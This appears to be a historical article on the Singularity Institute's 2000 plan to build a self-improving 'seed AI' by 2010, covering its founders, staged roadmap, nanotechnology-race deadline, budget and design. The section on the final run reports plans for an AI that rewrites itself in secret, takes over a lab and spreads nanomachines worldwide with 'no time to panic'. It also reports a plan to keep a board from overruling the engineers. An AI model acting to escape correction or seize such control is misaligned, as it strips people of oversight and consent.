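# The Singularity Institute's early plan to build a self-improving AI by about 2010

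## The Institute, its founders and the idea of seed AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American research charity that set out in July 2000 to build an artificial intelligence able to improve itself. Its founders expected such a program to redesign its own code repeatedly until it was more intelligent than any human being. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had published a road map that January proposing 2010 as the target date. The Institute never built the program. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and now argues on its website that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until researchers work out how to align such systems with human aims.

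People at the Institute had to change some of their views to get from the first position to the second, but not necessarily all of them. When AI will arrive, how hard it is to build and how hard it is to make safe are separate questions. Someone can think AI is close and fairly easy to build but very hard to make safe, or the reverse.

### The founders

In July 2000 Yudkowsky was twenty, a self-taught writer on AI who had been publishing designs for a machine mind on the web since 1998. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur. They met on Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would lift the limits on human life and intelligence, and both had been on it for several years. This account comes from Wikipedia's article on the Institute as it stood in 2005, which is preserved in a blog post titled *Yudkowsky* (2005). The article names only the two men as founders and dates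 the founding to 22 July. The Institute's own "About" page, which is better evidence on both points, gives 27 July 2000 as the day of incorporation and lists a third founder, Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology begun by Issa Rice, quotes the passage.

The new body was a nonprofit corporation under Georgia law, based in Atlanta. By September, Atkins was signing messages as its Director and Yudkowsky as its Research Fellow. In April 2001 it became a public charity and began to take tax-deductible donations, as Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*. Brian and Sabine Atkins supported it with their own money until November 2002, when personal financial trouble forced them to stop, according to a message in Yudkowsky (2002), *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*. They stayed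 on the board.

Yudkowsky worked full time on how to build the AI, and for nearly four years he was the Institute's only researcher. A second, the British software engineer Michael Wilson, joined as an associate in June 2004. The number of other staff is less certain. The 2005 Wikipedia article describes Tyler Emerson, who became executive director in March 2004, as the second full-time employee, but it also lists a full-time volunteer coordinator who started in 2002.

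### What the Institute meant by its terms

The word "Singularity" has spread since 2000 and picked up other meanings. Yudkowsky complains on his personal website that its meaning was much narrower when the Institute began, and that the kind he works on has little to do with Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The Institute used the word to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through technology. The idea came from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in a 1993 essay predicted "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence". Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, reproduced the Institute's explanation of the name: known physics breaks down at the centre of a black hole, and our picture of the future breaks down in the same way once it contains minds smarter than ours. The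 same passage allows for several routes to such minds, including enhanced human brains and direct links between brains and computers, but the Institute chose AI.

*The Plan to Singularity*, the road map of January 2000, uses a stricter sense. It says the goal of Singularitarians, the people working to bring the event about, was the existence of at least one mind beyond human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step (Yudkowsky, 2000). On that reading, a very clever program confined to a laboratory would not yet count as success.

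The Institute planned to get there by building a "seed AI", a term Yudkowsky coined. Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: AI*, a message to the Extropians list in November 1999, defines a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture, the overall plan by which its parts fit together. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again. It continues until it has got all it can out of the available hardware or has become intelligent enough to create nanotechnology, machinery that works at the scale of molecules, with which it can build whatever else it needs. In the Plan, the seed AI begins less intelligent than a human. This was much of the attraction, because the programmers would have to write only the seed. The statistician I. J. Good had described the same feedback decades earlier and called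 it an "intelligence explosion".

Suppose a program speeds up other programs by applying a hundred known tricks. Running it on its own code might make it twice as fast. Running the faster version on its own code would give no further speedup, because it has the same hundred tricks and has already used them all. To keep improving itself, the program would need a part that searches for new tricks, and those tricks would have to work on that part too.

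Suppose a program's first search takes a day and finds a trick that doubles the speed of searching. If each new trick is no harder to find than the last, the second search takes half a day, the third takes a quarter, and the endless series would fit into two days if the hardware allowed it. If each trick is instead three times as hard to find as the last, while speed still only doubles, each search takes one and a half times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes more than five weeks. When every round multiplies speed by *s* and difficulty by *d*, round *n* takes (*d*/*s*)^(*n*−1) days, and the total stays finite only if *d* is smaller than *s*. Both programs improve their own ability to improve, but only the first finds improvements faster and faster. The example also measures only speed. A seed AI would have to get better at deciding what to look for, and nobody had a measure for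 that.

The Institute used the term "hard takeoff" for self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. The definition includes no date, so a person could be sure that a working seed AI would lead to a hard takeoff and still expect to wait a century for someone to build one.

"Friendly AI", with a capital F, was the Institute's name for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity, and also for the study of how to build one. In the April 2001 statement *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky explained it as "goal architectures for benevolence". A goal architecture is the part of the design that determines what the AI tries to achieve, so a pleasant manner would not make a program Friendly. The possibility of a hard takeoff made the subject important, since an AI that no longer needs its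 programmers may also be one they can no longer correct.

### Artificial intelligence in 2000

Hardly anyone in AI research was attempting this at the time. The field had split into specialities, each with its own problems and tests. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Other groups worked on recognising speech, reading handwriting or scheduling, increasingly with statistical methods. Researchers had been wary of larger claims since the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems (programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules) collapsed and funding shrank.

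Yudkowsky argued in the Plan that the leading ideas in AI dated from the 1950s to the 1980s, when projects were small and computers weak. In his view, researchers had therefore adopted theories that promised success under those conditions, using a few simple principles and either a lot of hardware or a lot of stored knowledge. Yudkowsky thought that building a mind would instead take a great deal of original design. He judged the best existing AI to be Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that searched for useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. Eurisko was by then nearly twenty years old, and its source code was not available.

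A New York firm, Intelligenesis, was also developing a system, Webmind, with similarly general aims. Its founder, Ben Goertzel, later became the Institute's director of research. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had recently published popular books that treated human-level AI as feasible before 2040. According to the 2005 Wikipedia article, those books brought the Institute some of its early supporters. But Moravec and Kurzweil were forecasting what the growth of computing would make possible over several decades, while the Institute, a charity with one researcher, was proposing to build such an AI itself, and sooner.

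### The purpose on the tax forms

American charities state their primary purpose each year on a tax form called Form 990. According to Timelines, which cites the form for 2000, the Institute's entry from 2000 to 2006 was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The wording changed in 2007 and several times after that. Many later summaries describe the Institute's beginning differently. MIRI itself now writes on its history page that the three founders started it "with the goal of accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI".

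Statements from the time agree with the tax form about the Institute's purpose. In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, a member of the Extropians list, asked whether it would produce research about the coming Singularity or "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence", which Atkins (2000) passed on with approval in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*. In the statement of April 2001, the long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level. The Institute wanted to write the program itself, rather than speed up AI research in general by, for example, giving grants to university groups or lobbying.

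MIRI's later wording is fair about haste, though. The charter of a mailing list that Yudkowsky set up in spring 1999 described its members as interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible" (Yudkowsky, 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians*), and the Plan called 2010 acceptable and 2005 better. An organisation that intends to build something itself, and soon, is also trying to make it arrive earlier, so the two descriptions are consistent on this point.

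They differ on the word "Friendly". In the November 1999 message that defined seed AI, Yudkowsky replied to someone who had dismissed the fear of such a program turning on humanity that he "certainly" was not worrying about that either. By April 2001 the Institute had published a draft safety design and was starting to press the idea on other AI projects. Charities complete a Form 990 after the year it covers has ended, so the form for 2000 most likely dates from 2001. Its wording is good evidence of what the founders wanted by then but weaker evidence of what they wanted in July 2000, so it does not prove that they started the Institute out of concern for safety. Still, "accelerating progress" alone leaves out an aim that the Institute declared to the tax authorities in its first filing.

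### Chronology, 1998 to 2013

The dates are those in Timelines unless another source appears beside them.

- **1998:** Yudkowsky publishes the first version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, on how to design a machine mind.
- **11 April 1999:** The Singularitarian mailing list opens. Timelines has 11 March, following the list's charter, but the charter calls the day a Sunday, which 11 March was not. In the announcement, dated 5 April, Yudkowsky set the launch for 11 April, which was.
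- **1 January 2000:** Yudkowsky publishes version 1.0 of *The Plan to Singularity*.
- **6 February 2000:** The first message goes out on SL4, the mailing list on which the Institute later announced its plans and readers argued over them.
- **18 May 2000:** A rewritten *Coding a Transhuman AI* appears. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," wrote Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*.
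- **27 July 2000:** Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel incorporate the Institute.
- **15 June 2001:** The Institute publishes *Creating Friendly AI*, its safety design.
- **23 July 2001:** Work formally begins on Flare, a programming language meant for building the AI.
- **7 April 2002:** Yudkowsky announces a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a fuller theory of how a mind works.
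- **2003:** The Institute officially cancels Flare.
- **March 2004:** Tyler Emerson becomes executive director.
- **February 2005:** The Institute moves from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area.
- **13 May 2006:** The first Singularity Summit, a public conference, takes place at Stanford University.
- **2007:** The purpose on the tax form changes for the first time.
- **2008:** The Institute helps to fund the start of OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AI project.
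- **February 2009:** Yudkowsky starts LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning.
- **2010:** The Plan's target year. The purpose on the tax form changes again.
- **30 January 2013:** The Institute announces its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- **13 April 2013:** Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, announces less public outreach and a shift of research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI.

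## The January 2000 plan and its target date of 2010

Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropians list on 1 January 2000. The plan was as long as a short book and covered publicity, fundraising, patents and charity law as well as AI. In the announcement he wrote, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010."

The surviving copy of the Plan is version 1.0.10, which Yudkowsky last changed on 25 April 2001. By then he had added notes explaining that much of the Plan was obsolete. The notes are easy to tell from the rest because they mention the Institute's founding in July 2000. The headings of the main text match the list of contents in the January announcement. Yudkowsky may have altered some sentences after January, but the stages and the target date are unchanged.

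### Why the plan began with a programming language

Yudkowsky started with the last stage, the seed AI, and published a design for it in 1998. He later thought of turning a collection of programming tricks into a new programming language. In the early hours of 28 April 1999, he saw how the language might lead to a compiler that improves its own code, and the compiler to a seed AI. A compiler translates what a programmer writes into instructions a machine can run. That June, he told the Extropians list that he had just started mapping a path from the existing software industry to his 1998 design.

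Yudkowsky's plan relied on an industry to help develop the AI because he thought the job was too big for one team. In the Plan, he predicted that a project working alone would spend all its resources on a few simple algorithms and rudimentary tools. His model was the World Wide Web, where small groups had written the core protocols and everyone else had supplied the content. The Institute would publish the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may use, inspect and improve, and companies would then build on it for their own profit.

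For that to happen, the early AI had to be useful to companies. Yudkowsky proposed selling it as a tool for writing and debugging software, on the grounds that information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States. This work also suited the long-term aim, because an AI that learned to understand other people's programs would be acquiring the skill it would later need to understand its own.

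### The stages

The plan began with Flare, a programming language that would store programs and data in XML, a general format for labelled information, so that programmers and other programs could annotate any part of them. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of design notes but no finished design, and he apologised for "the sin of aggravated vaporware" in describing Flare at all. A cut-down version, Flare Zero, would offer 50 to 80 per cent of what he wanted. The programmers could start the AI in Python, an existing language, but Yudkowsky still wanted to fund Flare first. It was the easiest project on the list and the easiest to explain, he could hand it to another programmer, and it would give the Institute a success to point to. Without one, he feared, the Institute would be "just another AI project with one or two researchers".

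Meanwhile he would design Aicore, the AI toolkit. Its building blocks were "domdules", or domain modules, each of which would equip the AI to deal with one subject. For example, a company that wanted help with its cash flow would write a module containing a way to represent payments and balances, and small routines to detect simple facts about them, such as a bill that falls due every month. The Aicore system would supply planning, prediction and the analysis of causes. Once it had learned to look for anomalies in another subject, it could, with a little experience, look for them in cash flow too. Yudkowsky called the first version Chrystalyn because it would be "crystalline", meaning that human programmers would write its routines by hand and fix their meanings. This version would be able to improve itself only a little.

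The next releases would combine the two lines of work. Flare One, the full language, would come with an editor in which Aicore helped to find bugs. In Flare Two, at least a year later, the AI would be part of the language, so that programs could rely on some common sense. Aicore Two, written in Flare, would absorb outsiders' most popular modules and open a "Planetary AI Pool" through which copies of the AI worldwide could exchange what they had learned. Yudkowsky's plan called for an industry by this stage, with thousands of programmers adding to the system for their own reasons.

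Their work would make the self-optimizing compiler possible. Once the AI had modules for understanding Flare and other languages, it could translate any program into Flare and then into fast machine code. It could also translate machine code back into something readable, so it could read all of its own program. It could then rewrite itself to run faster. Yudkowsky did not think this would be enough to set off a Singularity. He expected the result to be a superbly optimized version of the same design, perhaps with a few new tricks, much like the program with a hundred tricks in the earlier example.

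In Aicore Three, the AI would learn the connections between modules, which people would have had to make by hand until then. Yudkowsky thought this too was "necessary, but not sufficient", because the system would still lack creativity.

Elisson, the seed AI, would supply it. The programmers would take the best Aicore available and explain every part of it to the AI in a form it could manipulate, from the code up to the reasons for the design. They would give the AI the goal of thinking better, and a way of judging whether one design for a mind served that goal better than another. The whole sequence depends on this step, but it is the least developed part of the Plan. Yudkowsky wrote, "We will add the spark of creativity". He argued that a search through all possible designs would in theory find any innovation, so a self-modifying mind that understands searching should be able to innovate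 in practice. But even a small program has far too many possible designs to search, so success depends on knowing where to look. The earlier stages would supply experience and labour for that problem without solving it.

### Eurisko as the benchmark

Yudkowsky did have one existing program to point to, Lenat's Eurisko. It stored what it knew as concepts with labelled slots. The science writer George Johnson described one of these concepts, "Energy Gun", from a war game between fleets of spaceships. One slot recorded that an energy gun is an offensive weapon, a defensive weapon and a physical object in the game, and another named the concept that held its firing range. Eurisko stored its rules of thumb in the same form, so a rule that altered concepts could also alter rules. Its successes were in the fleet game and in computer chip design.

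Eurisko's record mattered to the Plan for a commercial reason. Yudkowsky considered an AI's performance promising if it did at least one thing no human had done, because that might be profitable, and Eurisko had managed this in unrelated fields. He wrote that merely matching it "should be enough for the first stages". He was also encouraged that Eurisko was, in his view, the only attempt anyone had made at a whole artificial mind, so "there is no long history of failure to contend with". He thought the main talent it had required was a willingness to write every feature the program needed, however much work that took.

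Eurisko is a reasonable benchmark for Chrystalyn, because someone had built it, mostly alone, on the computers of around 1980. But it does not support the later stages, because it never learned to connect new subjects by itself or redesigned its own architecture, as those stages require. A single success is also weak evidence of how hard it would be to build such a program again, particularly when nobody can inspect the original.

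Yudkowsky thought that if the source code were available, a thousand programmers would be playing with it. According to LessWrong, it came to light after Lenat's death in 2023. The programmer white-flame, who reported finding it in public archives, wrote in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that it looked complete, but doubted that anyone would extend it without rebuilding it entirely. By then the code was forty years old and the field had turned to other methods, so this doesn't show what programmers would have done with it in 2000.

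### The final run

When Elisson showed signs of being able to go all the way, the Institute would need a computer large enough to run it. Yudkowsky considered three possibilities. The Institute might already own adequate hardware, or be able to rent some for a few days at "a couple of million bucks". If no adequate computer existed, it would try the best one available, fail, and continue its research until somebody built a better one. He did not say how much computing power would be adequate, so the Plan gives no way to tell which of the three was likely.

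Yudkowsky expected the AI to pass through the human level quickly. He argued that evolution had reached human intelligence by a process that did not feed back on itself, so there was no reason for a self-improving program to level off at the same place. He also thought that a little more intelligence around the human level would bring a lot more programming skill, since modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals would have been. The AI would then use a small laboratory in the Institute's basement to develop nanotechnology, probably within a couple of days, and spread tiny machines around the world to disable nuclear weapons. He added that he was no expert on nanotechnology and might be "totally off base".

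*>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), posted on 18 October 1999, gives an earlier version of this ending, with dates, in what Yudkowsky called his hoped-for timeline. From 1999 to 2007, "Nothing much happens." In July 2007 the Institute, already a familiar name in the press, asks to use January's "Planetary Computing Day", a monthly custom in which the world donates its spare computing power to a charity. The next day it announces in dull technical language that it is testing an AI. The seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008, and at nine in the morning, Eastern time, it begins to rewrite itself wholesale. By ten it controls the basement laboratory, by eleven its machines are multiplying in the atmosphere, and at two in the afternoon the Singularity happens everywhere, with "no time to panic".

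The post is partly a joke, and its year may come partly from the thread it appeared in, since January 2008 was 99 months away. But it does show that Yudkowsky wanted the end to come fast, and quietly enough that nobody outside one room would know in time to object. The Plan still aimed for secrecy but no longer used donated computers. Running the AI across the internet had been a major part of his earlier drafts, but he now thought it was too easy a target for regulators and protesters, and that rented supercomputers would attract less notice.

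He had also thought about opposition inside the Institute. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is almost ready and the board of directors loses its nerve or meddles with the design. His remedy was open code and staff contracts without penalties, so the engineers could leave, set up a new institute and carry on. He believed that the people who understood the AI best should decide how to program it, and that neither a board nor a public vote should overrule them.

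### Where 2010 came from

Yudkowsky presented the Plan as a description of how to change the future, not a prediction of it. He wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date" but "the probable deadline for beating other, more destructive technologies into play". He derived this deadline from a forecast about a different technology.

The calculation uses what Yudkowsky called CRNS time, for "Current Rate No Singularity". A CRNS date is the year in which a technology would arrive if work on it continued at its current pace and no other technology on his list arrived first and sped it up. He gave 2020 for AI. That date excluded any contribution of his own. In September 1999 he had explained it as the time AI researchers would need "to think their way out of a cardboard box" if he was not running things.

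The other date was for nanotechnology, with machines that could build copies of themselves. Eric Drexler, who had made the idea famous, was quoted in 1995 as expecting it in 2015. Adjusting for progress since then, Yudkowsky put the chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015 at 65 per cent, with an even chance by 2012. He then moved the even chance to 2010, "or earlier", to account for recent breakthroughs and investment. At current rates, AI would therefore come ten years too late. For AI to come first, the project had to do twenty years' work in ten, doubling the average rate of progress. To finish in 2005, it would have to quadruple that rate.

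By his estimate, an AI finished in 2010 would have had only an even chance of arriving before nanotechnology, which explains why he preferred 2005. If his earlier probability curve is shifted two years earlier along with its midpoint, and the 35 per cent outside the range is split equally between the two sides, the chance of nanotechnology arriving before 2005 is about one in six. Elsewhere in the Plan he was more pessimistic, and wrote that the real deadline might be "more on the order of 2005".

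He used the same dates to choose AI over other routes to greater intelligence. He put uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040 and saw no way to bring it forward by thirty years. He put adults with brains altered to make them more rational at 2015, earlier than AI, but he thought AI was much easier to speed up because money and programmers could go straight into it. Yudkowsky (1999) also pointed out in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, an exchange from August 1999, that brain surgery needs a hospital and imaging equipment, while people could at least try to run an AI on home computers.

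Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had not explained how he arrived at most of these numbers. However, his view of the gap between the two dates was fairly settled. In March 1999 he had given the Extropians list two pairs of estimates, which another member, den Otter, quoted in a reply. His realistic dates were 2020 for a seed AI and some time before 2015 for nanotechnological war. His most optimistic date for Elisson was 2006, and his earliest date for the war was 2003. The war came first in both pairs, and he gave humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of surviving.

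### The race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was more afraid of nanotechnological weapons built on purpose than of "grey goo", an accident many people feared at the time, in which self-copying machines consume everything they touch. In January 1999 he argued that the balance of terror that had restrained nuclear powers would not hold for nanotechnology, because a country could develop these weapons with less visible preparation than nuclear ones, would gain more by using them, and would have a better chance of winning with a first strike. He also argued that a nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to having them might attack at once.

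Yudkowsky also thought the attackers would be ready before the defenders. In the August exchange he estimated that, after the first nanotechnology, military weapons would take three months, spacecraft six months, shields against accidental grey goo a year, and a working colony on the Moon two years. He expected that there would never be a shield against deliberately made weapons. He could therefore treat the arrival of nanotechnology as the deadline, allowing hardly any time between the invention and the war.

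He also did not think anyone could stop it. If he talked the people he knew out of working on nanotechnology, others would do it, and he considered the people he knew "probably the best of all evils". He was thinking mainly of Zyvex, an American company that was trying to build molecular assemblers.

Billy Brown, another list member, had objected to the first step of this argument in late 1998. Brown wrote that a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, and somebody would have to design them all. Progress would therefore come "in baby steps", and no group would get far ahead of the rest. Brown predicted the speed of progress more accurately than Yudkowsky. Nobody had built a molecular assembler by the end of 2010, so the war had not happened either. If Yudkowsky had accepted the objection in 1998, he would have lost the deadline and most of his reason for hurrying,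 though he would still have wanted a Singularity.

Yudkowsky had remarked that AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, and that "the difference is that an AI can have a conscience". Den Otter replied in August 1999 that an artificial superintelligence would be a far more dangerous weapon than nanotechnology, since it could keep inventing new ways to get past any defence. Yudkowsky answered that this made little difference, because nanotechnological weapons would already be more than enough to destroy the world. He hoped that a self-improving AI would pass quickly from being too stupid to be dangerous to being too intelligent for anyone to misuse. But he admitted that he might not be worrying enough, and that any technology able to save the world might be able to blow it up two years earlier.

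Whether it was better to rush depends on how likely a hurried AI was to turn out well. Yudkowsky's rule was to multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total, although he wrote that in practice he only compared rough sizes. Suppose humanity has a 30 per cent chance of reaching a Singularity without a rush and a 50 per cent chance with one, and that a Singularity is worth 1 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster, the same as extinction. Suppose also that an AI built without hurry always turns out well, and one built in a hurry does so with probability *q*. Rushing is then worth 0.5*q* and waiting is worth 0.3, so rushing is better only if *q* is above 0.6. On these figures, someone who gives a hurried AI even odds of turning out well ought to wait, even if they fear nanotechnology as much as Yudkowsky did. He put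 no number on *q*, but he wrote in the Plan that "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity, which makes sense only if the great majority of them would be good.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a more cautious form of the argument in 2002. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes it. Bostrom reasoned that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. If superintelligence came first, it would help with the dangers of nanotechnology, but developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument concerns only the order in which the two arrive, so slowing down nanotechnology would satisfy it as well as speeding up AI. Yudkowsky's case for speeding up AI also depended on the claim that slowing down nanotechnology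 was impossible.

The essay mocks the reasoning by multiplying 10^52 possible future lives by a one in 10^40 chance of saving them, and concluding that donors should spend three quadrillion dollars. This is a fair criticism of arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but Yudkowsky's argument did not rely on one. He thought extinction was more likely than not and believed his project could make a real difference to the odds.

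The deadline also shaped several of his practical decisions. He ruled out venture capital because building a company first would take too long. He proposed a licence under which anyone who built on Aicore gave up the right to stop its developers from using a patented idea, since he expected the war to come before a patent's twenty-year term ended. His fallbacks in case nanotechnology arrived before AI included survival stations in space and a crude seed AI designed in advance. The Institute would run this AI by brute force on the very fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He considered it the most effective precaution because it would cut the time between the two inventions to almost nothing.

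### The schedule

The Plan gives dates only for its early stages, counted from the day Yudkowsky handed the design of Flare to another programmer. He warned that "all development times are wild guesses" and were more likely to lengthen than to shorten.

| Step | Time allowed in the Plan |
|---|---|
| Flare Zero released as open source | 6 to 12 months |
| Flare Zero stable enough for AI work | 1 to 2 years |
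| Complete design for the core of Aicore One | 6 to 12 months |
| Aicore One "does something cool" | 2 to 3 years |
| Aicore One ready for business use | about 1 year more |
| A substantial body of users | not before 4 years |
| Flare One | none; starts after feedback on Flare Zero |
| Flare Two | none, but at least 1 year after Flare One |
| Aicore Two and the Planetary AI Pool | none |
| Self-optimizing compiler | none, but after "a few years" of Flare and Aicore |
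| Aicore Three | none |
| Elisson, the seed AI | none |
| Final run | a few days on rented hardware |

"If we can seed an AI gold rush in four years", Yudkowsky wrote, "it should be possible to do the rest of the work in six." Counting from early 2000, the first four years would end in 2004 and the other six in 2010. He got the six years by subtracting four from ten, not by estimating the later work. He thought that scheduling anything beyond Flare Zero and Aicore One was "pointless and unrealistic", because he would have to revise the schedule completely and no current decision depended on it.

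This is a sensible way to run a research project, but it leaves the 2010 date poorly supported, because the plan gave estimates only for the steps that resembled ordinary software development, not for those nobody had ever done. The few hints about the later stages are not encouraging. If Aicore One was ready for business in 2003 or 2004, and "a few years" means three, the self-optimizing compiler would have arrived in 2006 or 2007. That left three or four years for Aicore Three, the invention of machine creativity and the final run. Some of the work could overlap, since Yudkowsky wanted the Elisson project to begin as soon as there was money for it, probably around Aicore Two. He joked that the schedule made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic".

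### The budget

Yudkowsky estimated that the project needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 in total to be sure of lasting three years. This would pay for him to work on Aicore and one other person to work on Flare. If nobody offered that much, he thought $30,000 might be enough to start work in the hope that donors would notice.

He arranged the later figures by the size of the Institute. Between $100,000 and $1 million would fund one or two projects. Around $10 million would pay for full development teams, professional writers and an office. With $100 million to $1 billion, the Institute could do deep research, run large publicity campaigns and have its own nanotechnology laboratory in the basement. He said the figures were guesses, "even with respect to the order of magnitude", and did not make clear whether they were yearly sums. They probably were, because he compared them only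 with the 1997 spending of the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology charity, which was $404,000.

The budget gives a clearer reason than the schedule to doubt the target date. Yudkowsky wrote that with $10 million the Institute could go as far along the Flare and Aicore timelines as it needed to, "given indefinite time". He thought it "may even be able to beat the nanowar deadline" only at the highest funding level. The 2010 date therefore depended on a budget of at least $100 million, and if that was a yearly figure, it was a thousand times his initial request. The Plan doesn't forecast when such money would come. He expected the Institute to move from one level to the next largely by luck, when a rich person from Silicon Valley took an interest. Donations never came near the highest level in the following decade, so the Plan's condition for meeting the deadline was not met.

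### The date after July 2000

In notes added after the Institute's founding, Yudkowsky withdrew most of this plan. He wrote that the Institute might not need an AI industry and did not currently plan to develop the AI as open source. A private team would design the seed AI in three stages, with the older strategy as a fallback if the problem turned out to be harder than he now expected. He credited the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in his new design of May 2000.

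In the January 2000 plan, 2010 was the project's deadline, whether or not the Institute was likely to meet it. By October, the year had become part of a forecast. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* reproduces a passage from the Institute's website that month, which gave a "best guess" that its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

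That same month Andrew Lias warned the Extropians list that AI researchers had repeatedly embarrassed themselves with over-confident estimates, and called it foolish to assert that an intelligence explosion would happen before a given time. In January 2001 another member asked why Yudkowsky's date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that nanotechnology had advanced faster than he expected, but that his main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed, previously 10^17 operations a second, by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand, which would make the new estimate 10^13 or 10^14. Brain cells fire at most about 200 times a second, so he reasoned that the brain uses enormous numbers of them at once for work that a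 fast processor could do one step at a time.

Samantha Atkins (not the co-founder Sabine Atkins) asked where she could find the development plan, the funding plan and the evidence. Yudkowsky answered that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. The Institute would first obtain tax-exempt status. He would then work out the design in enough detail for engineers to begin, the Institute would find the money and the engineers, and work would start. He gave no dates for these steps. A year earlier he had thought a mind too complex for any single project to build on a realistic budget. His estimate of the difficulty had fallen a long way since then, before anyone had written any of the AI's code.

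## The design for a mind, 2000 to 2002

Yudkowsky based his new confidence on a design for a mind, which he wrote up four times between September 1998 and April 2002. The first version, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, came out of an argument on the Extropians list. The philosopher Max More had challenged the claim that an AI as intelligent as a human would lead to one more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky tried to list every principle that would affect the outcome, then decided the list needed its own page. He posted it half finished, at 210 kilobytes.

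The rewritten version of May 2000 was shorter, at about 180 kilobytes. In a notice on the Foresight Institute's site, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, Yudkowsky called the finished sections complete in themselves and said he expected to extend the paper considerably. A third version, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, followed in 2001. The fourth, Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), is an academic paper for a book that Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin.

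### The five levels

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as a few equations explain motion. He thought a mind was more like a body, whose organs do different jobs and are useful only together. He thought physics envy also explained why nobody had reused Eurisko's methods. Researchers had treated the program as a failed theory of intelligence, he wrote, when they could have kept the parts that worked.

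Yudkowsky's design has five levels, each resting on the one below: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to program a high level directly and leave out the levels beneath it. He compared this to researchers who do not know how a computer adds and try to build an arithmetic machine by storing facts such as "two and two make four". They would need about eighteen billion billion entries to cover every pair of 32-bit numbers. They would complain of a "common-sense problem" for addition and blame their slow computers, though a short procedure working on the digits would handle every case. Yudkowsky believed that programs which store knowledge as links between words had the same problem, but he admitted that the analogy did not prove it.

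The code level corresponds to the neurons of a brain. Neurons are slow, but the brain makes up for this by having about a hundred trillion connections working at once, while a computer in 2002 took its steps one after another, at up to two billion a second. Suppose people remember things by comparing what they see with every stored memory at once. A programmer could write the same comparison and make it run as efficiently as the hardware allowed, or could look for a method better suited to a computer. Yudkowsky suggested, for example, a long calculation that would put similar memories into the same bin, so that the AI had to search only one bin. This method might well miss associations that people find obvious, and the AI would then have to compensate with longer chains of reasoning.

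A sensory modality is a sense together with the processing behind it. Yudkowsky took human vision as his model and thought the main job of a modality was to recognise the same thing under different conditions. Someone who tilts a chess pawn left and then right still sees the same pawn, although the signals from the eye have changed. Likewise, an AI with a sense for computer code should recognise two programs as the same if they produce the same series of numbers by slightly different methods.

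Yudkowsky recommended starting with something easier: a simulated world of billiard balls, then a Go board of 100 by 100 points, and only then code, the hardest of the three. The AI would receive accurate information about every ball, so it would not have to work out the scene from patterns of light. He had taken a different view three years earlier. In June 1999 a reader, Emlyn O'Regan, remarked that the first version of the document seemed to contain nothing about the environment in which the AI would run. Yudkowsky replied that an AI needed no artificial environment, because code was already its natural one.

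Programmers build the modalities, but the AI has to learn its concepts, which are patterns it extracts from experience. The AI must be able to recognise examples of a concept, apply the concept to something imagined, and form it without an impossible amount of computing. Recognising red is easy. Imagining a red lemon is harder, because the AI has to change the colour while keeping the texture and the curve of the surface. A program that painted the whole area red would produce only a lemon-shaped patch. Yudkowsky suspected that the difficulties multiplied when one pattern had to serve all these purposes.

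Thoughts combine concepts much as sentences combine words, and they change what the AI is imagining. The AI would store and reuse concepts but make up each thought for the occasion. Some processes would suggest thoughts, and others would judge whether those thoughts were useful or interesting. Deliberation, the top level, consists of sequences of thoughts that explain, predict or plan something. Yudkowsky wanted each thought to lead to the next without a fixed procedure, so that the AI could set aside a question it couldn't answer and carry on.

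### Learning "three" from billiard balls

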